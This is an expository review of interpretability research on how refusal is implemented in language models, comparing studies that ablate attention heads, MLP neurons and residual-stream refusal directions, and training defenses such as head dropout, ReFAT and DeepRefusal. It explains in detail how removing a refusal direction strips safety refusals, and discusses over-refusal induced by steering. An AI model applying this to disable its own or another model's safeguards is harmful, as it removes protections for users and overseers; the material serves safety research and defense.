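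A second set of results, from neurons selected with only eight harmful and eight harmless prompts, shows how much the effect can vary. Ablating these neurons reduced refusal from 89% to 5% in the Llama model and from 83% to 13% in the Qwen model. Llama-3.2-1B refused 43% of requests before any ablation in this set, compared with 90% in the first. Herring and colleagues attribute such differences to the smaller selection set, but the choice of neurons can't affect a model before any are ablated. Something else, perhaps the scoring, must have differed between the two sets.

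### Searching for a circuit that refuses by itself

Yu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *SafeEvo*, let an optimizer choose the neurons. They studied pretrained versions of Llama-3-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which already refuse some harmful requests, and for most tests a chat version of Mistral 7B. The model's weights stayed fixed. The optimizer only decided which MLP units belonged to a refusal circuit $C$ and which to the rest of the network, $\bar{C}$. In simplified form, it minimized

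$$\alpha\, L_{\text{refuse}}(C) + \beta\, L_{\text{comply}}(\bar{C}) + \lambda\, |C|$$

The first term is small if the model produces refusals with only the circuit's MLP units switched on. The second is small if the model gives harmful answers with the circuit switched off. The third keeps the circuit small.

The resulting circuits contained less than 1% of the parameters. Each model refused 50 of 50 harmful requests from a dataset the optimizer hadn't used when only the circuit's MLP units were active, and none when the circuit was removed. On a larger set of requests, the team compared removing the circuit with removing an equal number of random units.

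| Model | Refusal: intact | Circuit removed | Random units removed | Attack success: intact | Circuit removed | Random units removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55% | 0% | 38% | 48% | 91% | 49% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61% | 1% | 23% | 33% | 89% | 64% |
| Mistral 7B | 36% | 1% | 42% | 42% | 88% | 35% |

Removing the circuit had a much larger effect than random removal in all three models. But in Qwen, random removal still cut refusal by more than half and nearly doubled attack success. This makes the lack of a random control in the study by Herring and colleagues more of a problem, although they ablated a smaller share of neurons and their models had stronger refusal training.

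The optimization makes the results harder to interpret. In Llama-3-8B, the optimizer could switch about a million units on or off to make the model imitate examples of harmful answers. Choosing these settings is therefore a form of training, and it may partly create the compliance that the ablation seems to reveal. Ablating random units doesn't fully control for this, because the optimizer didn't select them.

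The isolated circuits' perfect refusal rate also needs careful interpretation. The optimizer's data contained only harmful prompts, so the optimization did not reward preserving the ability to distinguish them from harmless ones, and a circuit that answered every prompt with an apology would have passed the test.

Yu and colleagues also ran the search several times on the same model and got different circuits. The average overlap between two circuits, measured as the number of units in both divided by the number in at least one, was 0.26. Two circuits of equal size with this overlap share about 41% of their units. They take this as evidence that the model implements refusal redundantly.

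That conclusion is hard to reconcile with the ablation results. If the model contained several complete backups, another circuit should still produce refusal after one was removed, but refusal fell almost to zero. Refusal may depend on the units the circuits share. Or a circuit may produce refusal by itself only because the units that promote answering are switched off, and be overridden when they are active. In either case, finding several circuits that can produce refusal in isolation doesn't show that the intact model can use one in place of another.

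### Does refusal collapse when 1% of a circuit is gone?

In *From Detection to Refusal*, Chu, Sun and Weng (2026) divided refusal into stages. They first looked for heads that attend more to a word when it makes a request harmful, then for neurons and later heads that write along the refusal direction while the model is refusing. They propose that the early heads detect harm, the neurons strengthen the signal, and the later heads turn it into a refusal.

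To test whether these parts were necessary, they ablated the top-ranked ones and gave the models harmful requests with adversarial suffixes, strings of text that an algorithm had optimized to weaken refusal. The table gives the percentage of replies that a classifier judged safe.

| Share ablated | Llama 3 | Llama 2 | Mistral | Guanaco | Qwen2.5 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75 | 54 | 51 | 3 | 29 | 55 |
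| 1% | 2 | 40 | 14 | 9 | 7 | 19 |
| 5% | 2 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |

Chu and colleagues call the effect of removing 1% catastrophic and conclude that the circuit is not redundant. "Catastrophic" fits Llama 3, but Llama 2 kept most of its resistance, and Guanaco's score rose slightly.

The attack also makes the test a poor measure of redundancy. On plain harmful requests, five of the six intact models gave safe replies at least 99% of the time, so the adversarial suffixes had weakened refusal before the ablation. A part that isn't needed to refuse a plain harmful request may become necessary once an attack has suppressed others, just as the model in the earlier three-block example could lose one block but not two.

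This test included neither random ablations nor a check on reply quality, and another result in the paper shows why both matter. Moderately amplifying the heads that detect harm and produce refusals made the models safer. But when the team amplified a larger set too strongly, Llama 3's safety rate under the same kind of attack fell to 2% and Llama 2's to 1%. Strengthening these heads shouldn't remove refusal, so the extreme setting most likely damaged the models. A safety rate near zero can therefore indicate general damage, including in the ablation test.

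The paper does include a random control for an internal measure, how much the later refusal heads write along the refusal direction. Ablating the detection heads or safety neurons sharply reduced this, while ablating random heads or neurons hardly reduced it. This is good evidence that the parts are connected, but it doesn't show that the model stops refusing plain requests without them.

### Removing one part or many

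Much of the disagreement comes from how many parts each team removed and how it chose them.

| Parts removed | Why researchers chose them | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Each of 336 heads, one at a time | They tested every head | No change in refusal |
| Six heads together | They could induce refusal | Still refused strongly |
| 20 heads together | They attended most to a safety prompt | At most one refusal lost per model |
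| One head | Its ablation changed the output most | Attack success rose from 4% to 64% |
| 110 features in Llama | They lay near the refusal direction and affected the first word | Attack success rose from 8% to 70% |
| About 460 neurons in Llama | Their activity differed most between harmful and harmless prompts | Refusal fell from 90% to 34% |
| About 10,000 MLP units in Llama | The rest of the network complied without them | Refusal fell from 55% to 0% |

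The removals that greatly reduced refusal either involved at least a hundred parts or targeted a part chosen for the effect of removing it. A tiny percentage of a network's parts can still be a large number, and those parts can be spread across the network. Suppose 460 neurons each add 0.01 to a refusal signal, for a total of 4.6, and the model refuses if the total is above 2. The model would still refuse after losing any 250 of these neurons, but not after losing all 460. A researcher who tested them one at a time could correctly call refusal redundant, while one who removed them all together could correctly call it concentrated in 0.1% of the network's neurons.

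The four-stream model that Shi and colleagues tested shows the same contrast between intervening on one group of components and intervening on all of them. An ablation may also have to include the silent features, which become active only after other parts are gone. Even so, as in the OR circuit, redundancy among individual parts makes refusal hard to localize without making it hard to remove.

The kind of part removed may also matter. The two null results with the widest coverage came from removing attention heads, either each of 336 individually or the top 20 in three models. The studies by Herring and Yu ablated MLP units instead. Refusal could depend more on MLPs than on attention, but no study here removed comparable numbers of heads and neurons from the same model.

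### Inducing refusal and being necessary for it

The six heads passed a test of sufficiency and failed a test of necessity, as either head in the OR circuit would.

Chu and colleagues found a milder version of the same asymmetry when they patched the output of the detection heads between harmful and neutral prompts. They then measured how much of the normal difference in the refusal heads' output the patch accounted for. In five of the six models, adding the harmful signal to a neutral run produced 39–71% of the difference, while removing it from a harmful run eliminated only 20–35%. In Llama 3, the figures were 18% and 0.7%. Adding the signal had the larger effect in every model, as one would expect if the refusal heads also received it by other routes. The test doesn't show how much such routes affect behaviour, because it measured an internal signal and not the replies.

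The isolated circuits in *SafeEvo* passed a stricter test of sufficiency, since all the other MLP units were off. But refusing under those conditions is different from controlling refusal in the intact model, where other components can counteract the circuits.

### Did the ablation change the decision or the wording?

A model can stop saying "I can't help with that" and still not help. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) used a judge model to distinguish formal refusals from deflections, such as changing the subject, in Gemma-2-9B's replies. Before ablation, all replies to one set of harmful requests were formal refusals. Ablating one component of the refusal signal late in the network changed this to 75% formal refusals, 15% deflections and 10% neither. On another set of prompts, an ablation at an earlier layer reduced formal refusals from 65% to 40% and raised deflections from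 35% to 50%.

The most prominent features for the first component also changed with depth, from step-by-step guides and chemical reactions at layer 9 to apologies and safety warnings at layer 31. Ablation at a late layer could therefore remove the apology while leaving the model's assessment of the request largely intact.

This may explain part of what Herring and colleagues found. In the 16-layer Llama-3.2-1B, 87% of the 200 neurons that best distinguished harmful from harmless prompts were in the last three layers. Neurons that distinguished questions about capital cities, or correct from incorrect grammar, were almost as concentrated there, so the location isn't specific to refusal. The last layers come just before the model chooses its next word, so neurons there are plausible candidates for controlling how a refusal begins, though Herring and colleagues didn't test this separately from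 the decision to refuse.

Scores from a judge model support the same conclusion. Herring and colleagues used the model to rate how harmful and compliant the replies were, on a scale from 0 to 1. Across the Llama models, the average score rose by only 6%, even though refusal rates fell by 44–79%. Evidently, many of the lost refusals did not become useful harmful answers. In the Qwen models, the scores rose by 31%, so the ablation seems to have changed more than the wording in those models.

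### What each measure can miss

Counting refusal phrases can also make an ablation look weaker than it is. *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (2025) found that when researchers ablated 200 heads in a Qwen model, the model apologized and said it was not sure what the user meant in 46% of its replies. A keyword counter could count these confused replies as refusals.

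Measures of internal signals avoid the problem of wording, but they don't measure behaviour. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), for example, ranks attention heads and MLP blocks by how much ablating them changes the residual stream's projection onto a refusal direction. The paper states that this identifies parts that affect the projection and doesn't fully describe the circuit. The projection can fall without any change in the reply if later blocks compensate or read the signal along another direction.

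The evidence from Prakash and Yu is stronger on this point because both teams used classifiers that test for harmful content. An ablated model that merely deflected or stopped apologizing would be unlikely to score well on these. Both studies found that random ablations had less effect, although the difference was much clearer in the feature study. Yu and colleagues don't report how their ablated models performed on ordinary tasks. Prakash and colleagues found that ablating their features made the model slightly worse at predicting text than erasing the refusal direction did, since the features also represent things other than refusal.

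## Do the separate routes share one refusal direction?

Removing heads or neurons ends refusal only if a researcher finds enough of the right ones. Arditi and colleagues avoided that search by removing a direction from the residual stream throughout the network. If all the parts that contribute to refusal write along that direction, removing it stops them all, including backups that nobody has identified.

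### Measuring the direction and erasing it

Arditi and colleagues gave each model 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions. They recorded the stream vector at one layer and one token position after the instruction, averaged it over each group, and subtracted one average from the other:

$$r = \mu_{\text{harmful}} - \mu_{\text{harmless}}$$

Dividing $r$ by its length gives $\hat r$, which has length one. Directional ablation removes from a stream vector $x$ the part that lies along $\hat r$:

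$$x' = x - (\hat r \cdot x)\,\hat r$$

In two dimensions, if $\hat r = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $x = (4, 3)$, then $\hat r \cdot x = 4.8$ and $x' = (1.12, -0.84)$. The new vector has no component along $\hat r$, and its perpendicular component is unchanged. The team removed the component along $\hat r$ after every block and at every token position, so no later block received it.

They also ran the reverse test, adding $r$ to the stream at a single layer while the model processed a harmless request. This moves the average harmless vector onto the average harmful one. As with patching, removal tests whether the direction is necessary for refusal, and addition tests whether it is sufficient.

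Each layer and token position gives a slightly different $r$, so Llama-3 8B had 160 candidates. The team chose one per model by its effect on a separate set of prompts. They rejected candidates that noticeably changed replies to harmless requests. They also rejected all candidates from the last fifth of the layers, because a direction that late might only block the word "I" at the start of "I cannot".

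The tests covered 13 chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. The intact models refused nearly all of 100 harmful requests. With the direction removed, they refused far fewer and gave unsafe answers instead. Adding the direction made the models refuse harmless requests. For example, Gemma 7B refused to list the health benefits of yoga because yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful".

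Removing the direction did little other damage. Scores on most tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less than a point on average. The exception was TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats popular falsehoods. Its scores fell by 1 to 6 points in all 13 models. Some of its questions concern conspiracy theories and stereotypes, where refusal training could plausibly affect the answer.

Llama 2 also gave an early sign that refusal doesn't depend on the direction alone, since it could evidently still refuse without the direction if its instructions told it to be safe. Without its default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety rules, the edited 7B model answered 80% of the harmful requests in a benchmark, compared with 23% with the prompt. For the 70B model, the figures were 63% and 4%. Llama 2's system prompt made little difference to an edited Qwen 7B, which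 answered 76% of the requests with that prompt and 79% with its own.

### Why the number of writers doesn't matter

The final stream is a sum of vectors, so its dot product with $\hat r$ is a sum of numbers:

$$\hat r \cdot x_L = \hat r \cdot x_0 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} \hat r \cdot f_l(x_{l-1})$$

Each term is the amount that one block adds along the refusal direction. Directional ablation resets the total to zero after every addition, whether it comes from one block or from sixty. This also counters self-repair, in which a dormant backup becomes active because another part contributes less. Ablation removes the backup's contribution too, provided that the backup writes along $\hat r$.

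Several components seem to write along the refusal direction. In Qwen 1.8B, the eight attention heads that wrote most strongly along it were in four layers. When Arditi and colleagues appended an adversarial suffix to harmful requests, these heads attended to the suffix instead of the request, and their output along the direction fell sharply.

The architecture doesn't require every block to write its refusal signal along the same direction. By the argument about cuts, only the full state of the stream lies on every route, and a block could use any of thousands of perpendicular directions. The ablation therefore works because of what these models learned.

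It doesn't quite show that every part writes along $\hat r$, though. As in the variant of the three-block example, a later block might read the signal along $\hat r$ and raise the score of "Sorry" along some other direction $s$. Ablating $\hat r$ everywhere would remove the signal that block reads. So the refusal routes could share an intermediate step in the computation instead of a final signal.

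### Does each layer need its own direction?

In a July 2026 replication on Llama-3.1-8B, the researcher swept over the layers and selected layer 12, which Arditi and colleagues had also used for Llama-3 8B. The researcher then used 100 harmful requests to compare three ways of removing the direction. The refusal score in the table comes from the model's logits, and a lower score means the model is less likely to refuse.

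| Direction removed | Success rate | Refusal score |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 12's direction, at every layer | 97% | −3.67 |
| Each layer's own direction | 97% | −0.98 |
| Each layer's own direction, with layer 12 left alone | 98% | −0.96 |

The researcher concluded that refusal is redundant across layers and that no single layer is necessary. That may be true, but leaving out layer 12 is a weak test of it.

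Whatever lies along the refusal direction after layer 12 travels on to layer 13 through the residual connection, and the ablation at layer 13 can remove it there. How much it removes depends on how well the two layers' directions align. Let $c$ be their cosine similarity, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular. If the stream contains an amount $a$ along layer 12's direction, then removing layer 13's direction leaves

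$$a\,(1 - c^2)$$

Only about 10% of the signal survives when $c = 0.95$, compared with 51% when $c = 0.7$. The researcher didn't report these similarities, but a single layer usually changes the stream only a little, so neighbouring directions are probably close. If so, skipping layer 12 would let the signal through for only one layer.

The direction measured at layer 12 reflects earlier layers as well as layer 12, because the residual stream at that depth contains everything they wrote. A better test of redundancy would stop only the blocks in layer 12 from writing along the direction. Another would erase the direction up to some depth and check whether later blocks write it again.

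The success rates also can't show a difference between using one direction and using a direction per layer, because both methods succeeded 100% of the time. Keyword matching had counted a few replies as refusals, but the researcher read them and found that they were misclassified.

The refusal scores are more informative. Reusing layer 12's direction everywhere lowered the score further than giving each layer its own direction did. If every layer had a separate refusal signal, tailoring the removal to each layer should have worked better. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues similarly found in 2025 that ablating mean-difference directions from several layers together worked no better than ablating one. The averages from different layers seem to measure much the same thing.

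### Cones of refusal directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, nevertheless argue that refusal has more than one direction. They searched for directions by optimization instead of taking averages. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until removing it made the model answer harmful requests and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones. They also optimized the vector so that removing it left replies to harmless requests unchanged.

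The optimized directions had smaller side effects. Removing the mean-difference direction lowered Gemma 2 9B's score on TruthfulQA from 61.1 to 52.8, while removing an optimized direction lowered it only to 56.7. The mean-difference direction evidently includes some things that aren't needed for refusal.

They then looked for whole regions of refusal directions. Given perpendicular vectors $b_1, \dots, b_N$ of length one, a cone is the set of all combinations

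$$\lambda_1 b_1 + \lambda_2 b_2 + \dots + \lambda_N b_N, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0$$

apart from the zero vector. With two vectors, the cone is the quarter of a plane that lies between them. The optimization aimed to make every direction in the cone control refusal. It found cones with up to five dimensions in the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models tested. The worst directions sampled from a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

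Removing one of the five perpendicular directions from the cone was often enough to get harmful answers. That fits better with steps in a chain, or with contributions that must all be present to reach a threshold, than with five refusal mechanisms that back one another up. If each direction could produce refusal by itself, as in the OR circuit, the model would still refuse after one was removed.

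Perpendicular directions can also belong to one mechanism. Suppose a block reads the stream's component along $s$ and writes twice that amount along $\hat r$. Even if the two directions are exactly perpendicular, ablating $s$ before the block leaves the block nothing to write along $\hat r$. Wollschläger and colleagues observed this kind of link when they optimized a refusal direction to be perpendicular to the mean-difference direction. Removing either direction weakened the other in later layers.

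This led them to a stricter criterion, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one doesn't change the cosine similarity between the other and the residual stream at any layer. By adding this requirement to the optimization, they found several refusal directions that barely affected one another.

Removing these directions one at a time worked less well, and the directions found later in the search had lower success rates. In Gemma 2 2B, however, the success rate rose steadily as more of them were removed together, and removing four or more worked better than removing the mean-difference direction. This is much better evidence of separate mechanisms than the cones are, because each direction contributed part of the effect that the others didn't.

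The optimizer may still have found directions that the model rarely uses. To check this, Wollschläger and colleagues optimized adversarial suffixes to suppress the first independent direction, and these suffixes got harmful answers 36% of the time. A prompt can therefore affect that direction. But they also optimized the suffixes to elicit an answer, so we can't tell whether suppressing the direction caused the successes. They also generated the training examples using the mean-difference direction, and they acknowledge that sharing the same target replies may have kept the search from finding more distinct mechanisms.

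### Different reasons to refuse

Models also decline requests that aren't dangerous, such as those that ask for something the model can't do or leave out information it needs. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, computed a separate direction for each of eleven sets of prompts, which covered safety, missing information, unsupported requests and harmless requests that models wrongly refuse. In Gemma-2-9B, the cosine similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

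This alone shows only that the directions differ. Each direction is an average over prompts of one type, so it will contain traces of that type's topic and wording even if the model refuses every type through the same mechanism.

Adding any of the eleven directions had much the same effect on refusal rates. At the strengths reported for Gemma, every direction made the model refuse at least 92% of harmful and 93% of harmless requests. Rates this high will hide many differences between directions, but the trade-off between refusing harmful requests and accepting harmless ones was also similar at lower strengths. The style of refusal varied more. For example, one direction produced replies about being an AI, while others produced safety warnings or short expressions of confusion.

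Removing the directions gave less uniform results. The table shows the percentage of previously refused prompts that the models stopped refusing, for five of the directions tested.

| Source of the direction | Gemma 2 | Llama 3 | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 2 | 14 | 13 |
| Crime | 14 | 39 | 48 |
| Wrongly refused harmless requests | 4 | 33 | 74 |
| Incomplete requests | 0 | 18 | 1 |
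| A mixture of all eleven sets | 81 | 70 | 87 |

The mixture is still a single direction, yet in Gemma and Llama it worked far better than the direction from any one category. Geometry helps explain why. Suppose all eleven directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5 with one another. By the formula used for layers 12 and 13, removing one direction removes only 25% of a signal along another. Their average has a similarity of about 0.74 with each, so removing it removes 55% of the signal along every one. If the model refuses only when the signal exceeds some threshold, that difference could determine whether it refuses in most cases.

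The low figures for general safety are still surprising, given how well Arditi and colleagues' directions worked. Joad and colleagues also state that ablating a safety direction made refusals collapse on their safety prompts and left refusal rates of 0.3 to 0.5 on the other kinds, which is hard to reconcile with the change of only 2% in Gemma on the pooled test. The mixture's success is the more reliable result because it held in all three models, and it supports a large shared component.

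Mistaken refusals seem to be less uniform than proper ones. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (Maskey, Dras and Naseem, 2026) reports that Llama-3.1-8B sometimes refused legitimate tasks, such as translating a sentence that mentioned violence. The direction for these mistaken refusals varied with the task, and its average similarity to the direction for harmful requests was 0.41 at layer 17. Ablating the harmful-request direction lowered refusal of harmful requests from 68% to 20%, but it reduced mistaken refusals by less. Steering each task separately eliminated the mistaken refusals and preserved more of the proper ones. The two kinds of refusal probably depend on partly different signals, since they differ in their response to ablation as well as in their directions.

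### Removing one kind of refusal and leaving another

The clearest case of selective removal comes from *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, which distinguished formal refusals from deflections in Gemma-2-9B. It compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals of questions about the model itself, such as requests to reveal its system prompt. At layer 20, the directions for these two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.25. The study then ablated the 250 sparse autoencoder features most associated with each kind.

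| Features ablated | Harmful requests refused | Questions about the model refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harm-related | 55% | 100% |
| Self-related | 95% | 35% |

Each ablation mostly affected its own kind of refusal, which would not happen if all the kinds relied on a single shared signal. The findings therefore show that the kinds of refusal are partly separate at this layer, in mechanism as well as geometry. However, much of the drop in refusals to questions about the model was a change from formal refusal to deflection, and the study used only 10 to 20 test prompts per category.

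The study also compared layers 9, 20 and 31, with a judge model scoring compliance from 0 to 5. Ablating harm-related features raised compliance with harmful requests by 0.05, 0.85 and 0.75 points at the three layers. Ablating self-related features raised compliance with questions about the model by 0.35, 0.20 and 0.20. The paper takes these different patterns across layers as support for two separate circuits, rather than two detectors that feed one shared refusal stage.

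This part of the evidence is weak. At layer 20, the confidence interval for the self-related effect included zero. At layer 31, ablating harm-related features also raised compliance with questions about the model by 0.65 points. A shared late stage that puts refusals into words could explain this increase at least as well.

Another experiment suggests such a stage. Adding the direction for harmful requests at layer 20 while the model responded to questions about itself raised the rate of terms such as "harmful" and "illegal" from 2.6 to 10.4 per 100 tokens. The model still refused, but it gave danger as the reason.

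### Recognizing harm and deciding to refuse

Arditi and colleagues warned that their "refusal direction" might represent harm or danger instead, since models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. To separate harmfulness from refusal, *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used harmful requests that models mistakenly answered and harmless ones they mistakenly refused.

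Zhao and colleagues looked at two token positions. At the last token of the request, the vectors grouped by harmfulness, so a harmful request that the model went on to answer resembled other harmful requests. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the formatting markers, the vectors grouped by whether the model was about to refuse or comply, so the same request resembled those that the model accepted. The team computed a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. They found that the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, a 2026 study, reports 0.16 for GPT-OSS, an open-weight model from OpenAI.

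A low similarity between directions measured at different tokens could simply reflect the tokens themselves. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed harmfulness directions in the same way for 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the last token of the request explained how far each request's vector pointed along the direction. For example, if more harmful than harmless requests in the dataset end with a full stop, the direction will partly measure punctuation. After the study corrected for the last token, some signal remained, and it was about as consistent between matching runs as the refusal direction was.

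Better evidence comes from a test in which judging a request harmful and refusing it produce different answers. Zhao and colleagues asked models whether a request could cause harm and had them answer "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request, the models normally answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction changed this to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The researchers concluded that the harmfulness direction, unlike the refusal direction, changes the model's assessment of a request.

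The second half of that conclusion is weaker than the first, because "No" is also a refusal word. If the refusal direction promotes such words, the model will answer "No" whatever its assessment. This apparently happened with harmful requests, where adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". When a reader of the team's summary of *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately* questioned whether this counts as refusal, the team replied that the direction may work in a shallow way, by directly eliciting refusal words. Still, the two directions had opposite effects on the answer to the same question, so they have different functions.

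Two directions can have different functions and still be part of the same route to refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction to harmless requests also made the models refuse them, as one would expect if the model first detects harm and then uses that information to determine whether to refuse. Refusal would then require both steps, so removing the second would be enough to end it.

Zhao and colleagues found that some jailbreaks suppressed the refusal signal but left much of the harmfulness signal in place. A detector they built from Qwen2's harmfulness signal correctly classified 75% of jailbreaks that relied on persuasion, compared with 18% for Llama Guard 3, a separate model trained to detect harmful content.

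### Repairing a model is harder than disabling it

Most of these experiments try to weaken a safety behaviour, but in 2026 a researcher tried to restore one in a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned to give dangerous medical advice. The researcher ran the original and damaged models on the same questions and copied the outputs of 17 attention heads from the original into the damaged one. For comparison, the researcher removed from the damaged model a single direction, which was the difference between the two models' average internal states. A judge model that didn't know which version had written each answer rated replies to 36 questions.

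| Version | Safe | Borderline | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 5 | 1 |
| Damaged | 3 | 4 | 29 |
| Damaged, 17 heads copied | 27 | 8 | 1 |
| Damaged, one direction removed | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Copying the heads repaired nearly all the damage, much more than removing the direction did. In a version of Llama-3.1-8B with the same kind of damage, copying 14 components raised the number of safe answers from 3 to 19 out of 30, compared with 24 for the original model.

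The comparison is uneven. Each head in this Qwen model outputs 128 numbers per token, so copying 17 heads brings in 2,176 numbers that the original model computed for that question, while removing a direction only sets one number to zero. The researcher also chose those heads from 1,008 candidate components by how much they improved answers to medical questions. The behaviour studied was bad advice, which may not work like refusal.

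Even so, the result fits what happens when researchers add the refusal direction to a model. The model then refuses even harmless requests, such as questions about yoga. A single direction can cause refusal without determining which requests the model should refuse. That depends on the content of each request, and the 17 heads could carry information about that content because their outputs changed with the question.

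### Many writers, few directions

The independent directions and the selective ablations in Gemma are good evidence that refusal involves more than one mechanism. They don't make it much harder to remove, because directional ablation extends easily to several directions. If $b_1, \dots, b_k$ are perpendicular and have length one, then

$$x' = x - \sum_{i=1}^{k} (b_i \cdot x)\, b_i$$

removes all of them, and the sum over blocks applies to each one separately. However many heads and neurons write along these directions, their contributions disappear. Gemma-2-9B's stream has 3,584 dimensions, so five directions make up 0.14% of it.

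Refusal can survive the loss of any one head and still be easy to weaken because the parts that produce it share a few directions. Finding those parts means searching hundreds of heads and hundreds of thousands of neurons, including backups that become active only when other parts are removed. To weaken refusal, an attacker needs to find only the shared directions. For ordinary harmful requests, the difference between the model's average activations on harmful and harmless prompts is often close enough. A defense would have to make refusal depend on many more directions, or on directions that can't be removed without also removing the model's ability to answer ordinary questions.

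## Can training make refusal harder to strip out by spreading it?

Ordinary safety training does little to spread refusal out, because the training error is already low once a few heads or a single direction produce the right reply. Several teams have therefore switched off heads or removed the refusal direction during training, so that the model has to learn other ways to refuse. Other defenses try to make the direction hard to measure, and one leaves refusal removable but corrupts the answers attackers get after removing it.

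### Switching off heads at random

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* starts from an ablation test on four Llama and Qwen chat models. For each harmful prompt, the team scored every head by how much of its output at the last token lay along the refusal direction:

$$s_h = \frac{|o_h \cdot r|}{\lVert r \rVert}$$

After the 50 highest-scoring of its 1,024 attention heads were switched off, Llama-3-8B gave a detailed answer to a harmful request it had previously refused.

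That figure comes from one worked example, but harmful replies also became much more common across a set of 50 prompts as the team removed more heads. With around 200 heads removed, the replies became very short or incoherent. The team ranked the heads separately for each prompt, so there is no fixed set of 50 heads responsible for refusal, although in Llama 2 a few heads ranked near the top for every prompt. The score also leaves out the sign, so a head that writes against the refusal direction can rank as high as one that writes along it.

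Removing these heads has a much larger effect than switching off the 20 heads that attended most to a safety prompt, probably because this team removed more heads and ranked them by their outputs instead of by what they attended to.

The team trained the models with attention-head dropout to spread refusal over more heads. On every harmful example, the training switched off each head with probability one half and doubled the output of the rest to keep the expected total the same. Each model had to reproduce its own earlier replies to 256 harmful instructions with dropout, and its earlier replies to harmless instructions with all heads working.

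This favours spreading the refusal signal across heads because the total then varies less. Suppose $n$ heads each write $1/n$ of the signal. After the random dropping and doubling, the total still averages 1, with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n}$. If one head writes the whole signal, it is missing half the time, but with 100 heads the total is rarely more than 0.2 away from 1.

After the training, harmful replies rose much more slowly as the team removed heads. The rate of harmful replies under four jailbreak methods also fell, from 38–100% to at most 2% in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen. Qwen2 improved less, and one method still worked 21% of the time. MMLU scores fell by about a point in three models and held steady in Qwen2, and refusal of harmless but risky-sounding requests changed by less than 2.5 points.

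These comparisons are with the original models, which hadn't had the extra training on harmful requests, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from dropout. Dropout makes more components write the refusal signal, but directional ablation would still work if they all wrote along one direction.

### Removing the direction during training

Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024) found in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training* that four kinds of jailbreak all push the residual stream away from the refusal direction. When the researchers reset the stream's component along that direction to its usual value for harmful requests, the jailbreaks mostly stopped working. A model that can refuse without the direction should therefore resist both jailbreaks and ablation.

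Their method, ReFAT, trains a model to refuse 5,000 harmful requests. On a random share $p$ of the passes, it removes the refusal direction from the stream at every layer. The model also learns to answer 5,000 harmless requests with the stream intact. In simplified form, the loss is

$$L = -p\,\log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful, direction removed}) - (1-p)\,\log P(\text{refusal} \mid \text{harmful}) - \log P(\text{answer} \mid \text{harmless})$$

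averaged over the examples. Training can move the direction, so ReFAT measures it again every four steps. To keep the first term small, the model has to recognize harmful requests from whatever else the stream contains.

ReFAT removes the direction only on harmful prompts, so the model could learn a shortcut, treating the missing component as a sign of harm. This is unlikely to explain all of the results, because in the test the team set the component to its average on harmless prompts instead of to zero. The table gives the attack success rate in that test.

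| Model | Original | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 53% | 51% | 10% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 70% | 21% |
| Gemma-7B | 93% | 44% | 19% |

The middle column is the important control, showing models trained on the same refusals with the direction left in place. In Llama 3, that training made almost no difference. Removing the direction still tended to make the ReFAT version of Llama 3 open in a playful or friendly tone, as it did with the original model, but the ReFAT version then declined the request.

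In this study, the side effects were small. MMLU scores fell by less than a point in Llama 3 and Mistral and rose slightly in Gemma. Mistral answered 88% of harmless requests that sound risky, down from 92%, but ordinary refusal training lowered the figure by the same amount.

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents DeepRefusal, which removes the refusal direction at random layers and tokens during training. It picks each layer with probability $p$, and each token within a chosen layer with probability $p$, so the chance of removal at any one layer and token is $p^2$. The model learns to write the refusal signal again in the blocks after a removal. Some training replies also begin with part of a harmful answer, after which the model has to return to refusing.

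Xie and colleagues varied $p$ in Llama-3-8B. The last column shows how often the model refused harmless requests chosen because they resemble harmful ones.

| $p$ | Places where the direction is missing | Attack success under ablation | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 1% | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 9% | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 25% | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 49% | 0% | 40.5% |
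| 1 | 100% | 0% | 49.5% |

Protection appears abruptly between $p = 0.3$ and $p = 0.5$, while the number of mistaken refusals keeps rising. At $p = 1$, the model can't rebuild the signal along the same direction, because the training erases it everywhere. The model has to rely on other evidence of harm, which may separate harmful from harmless requests less well. This would explain the mistaken refusals, though the study didn't test it.

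The team chose $p = 0.5$. At that setting, the MMLU score hardly changed, but the score on school maths problems fell from 75.4 to 72.4 and the conversation quality score fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

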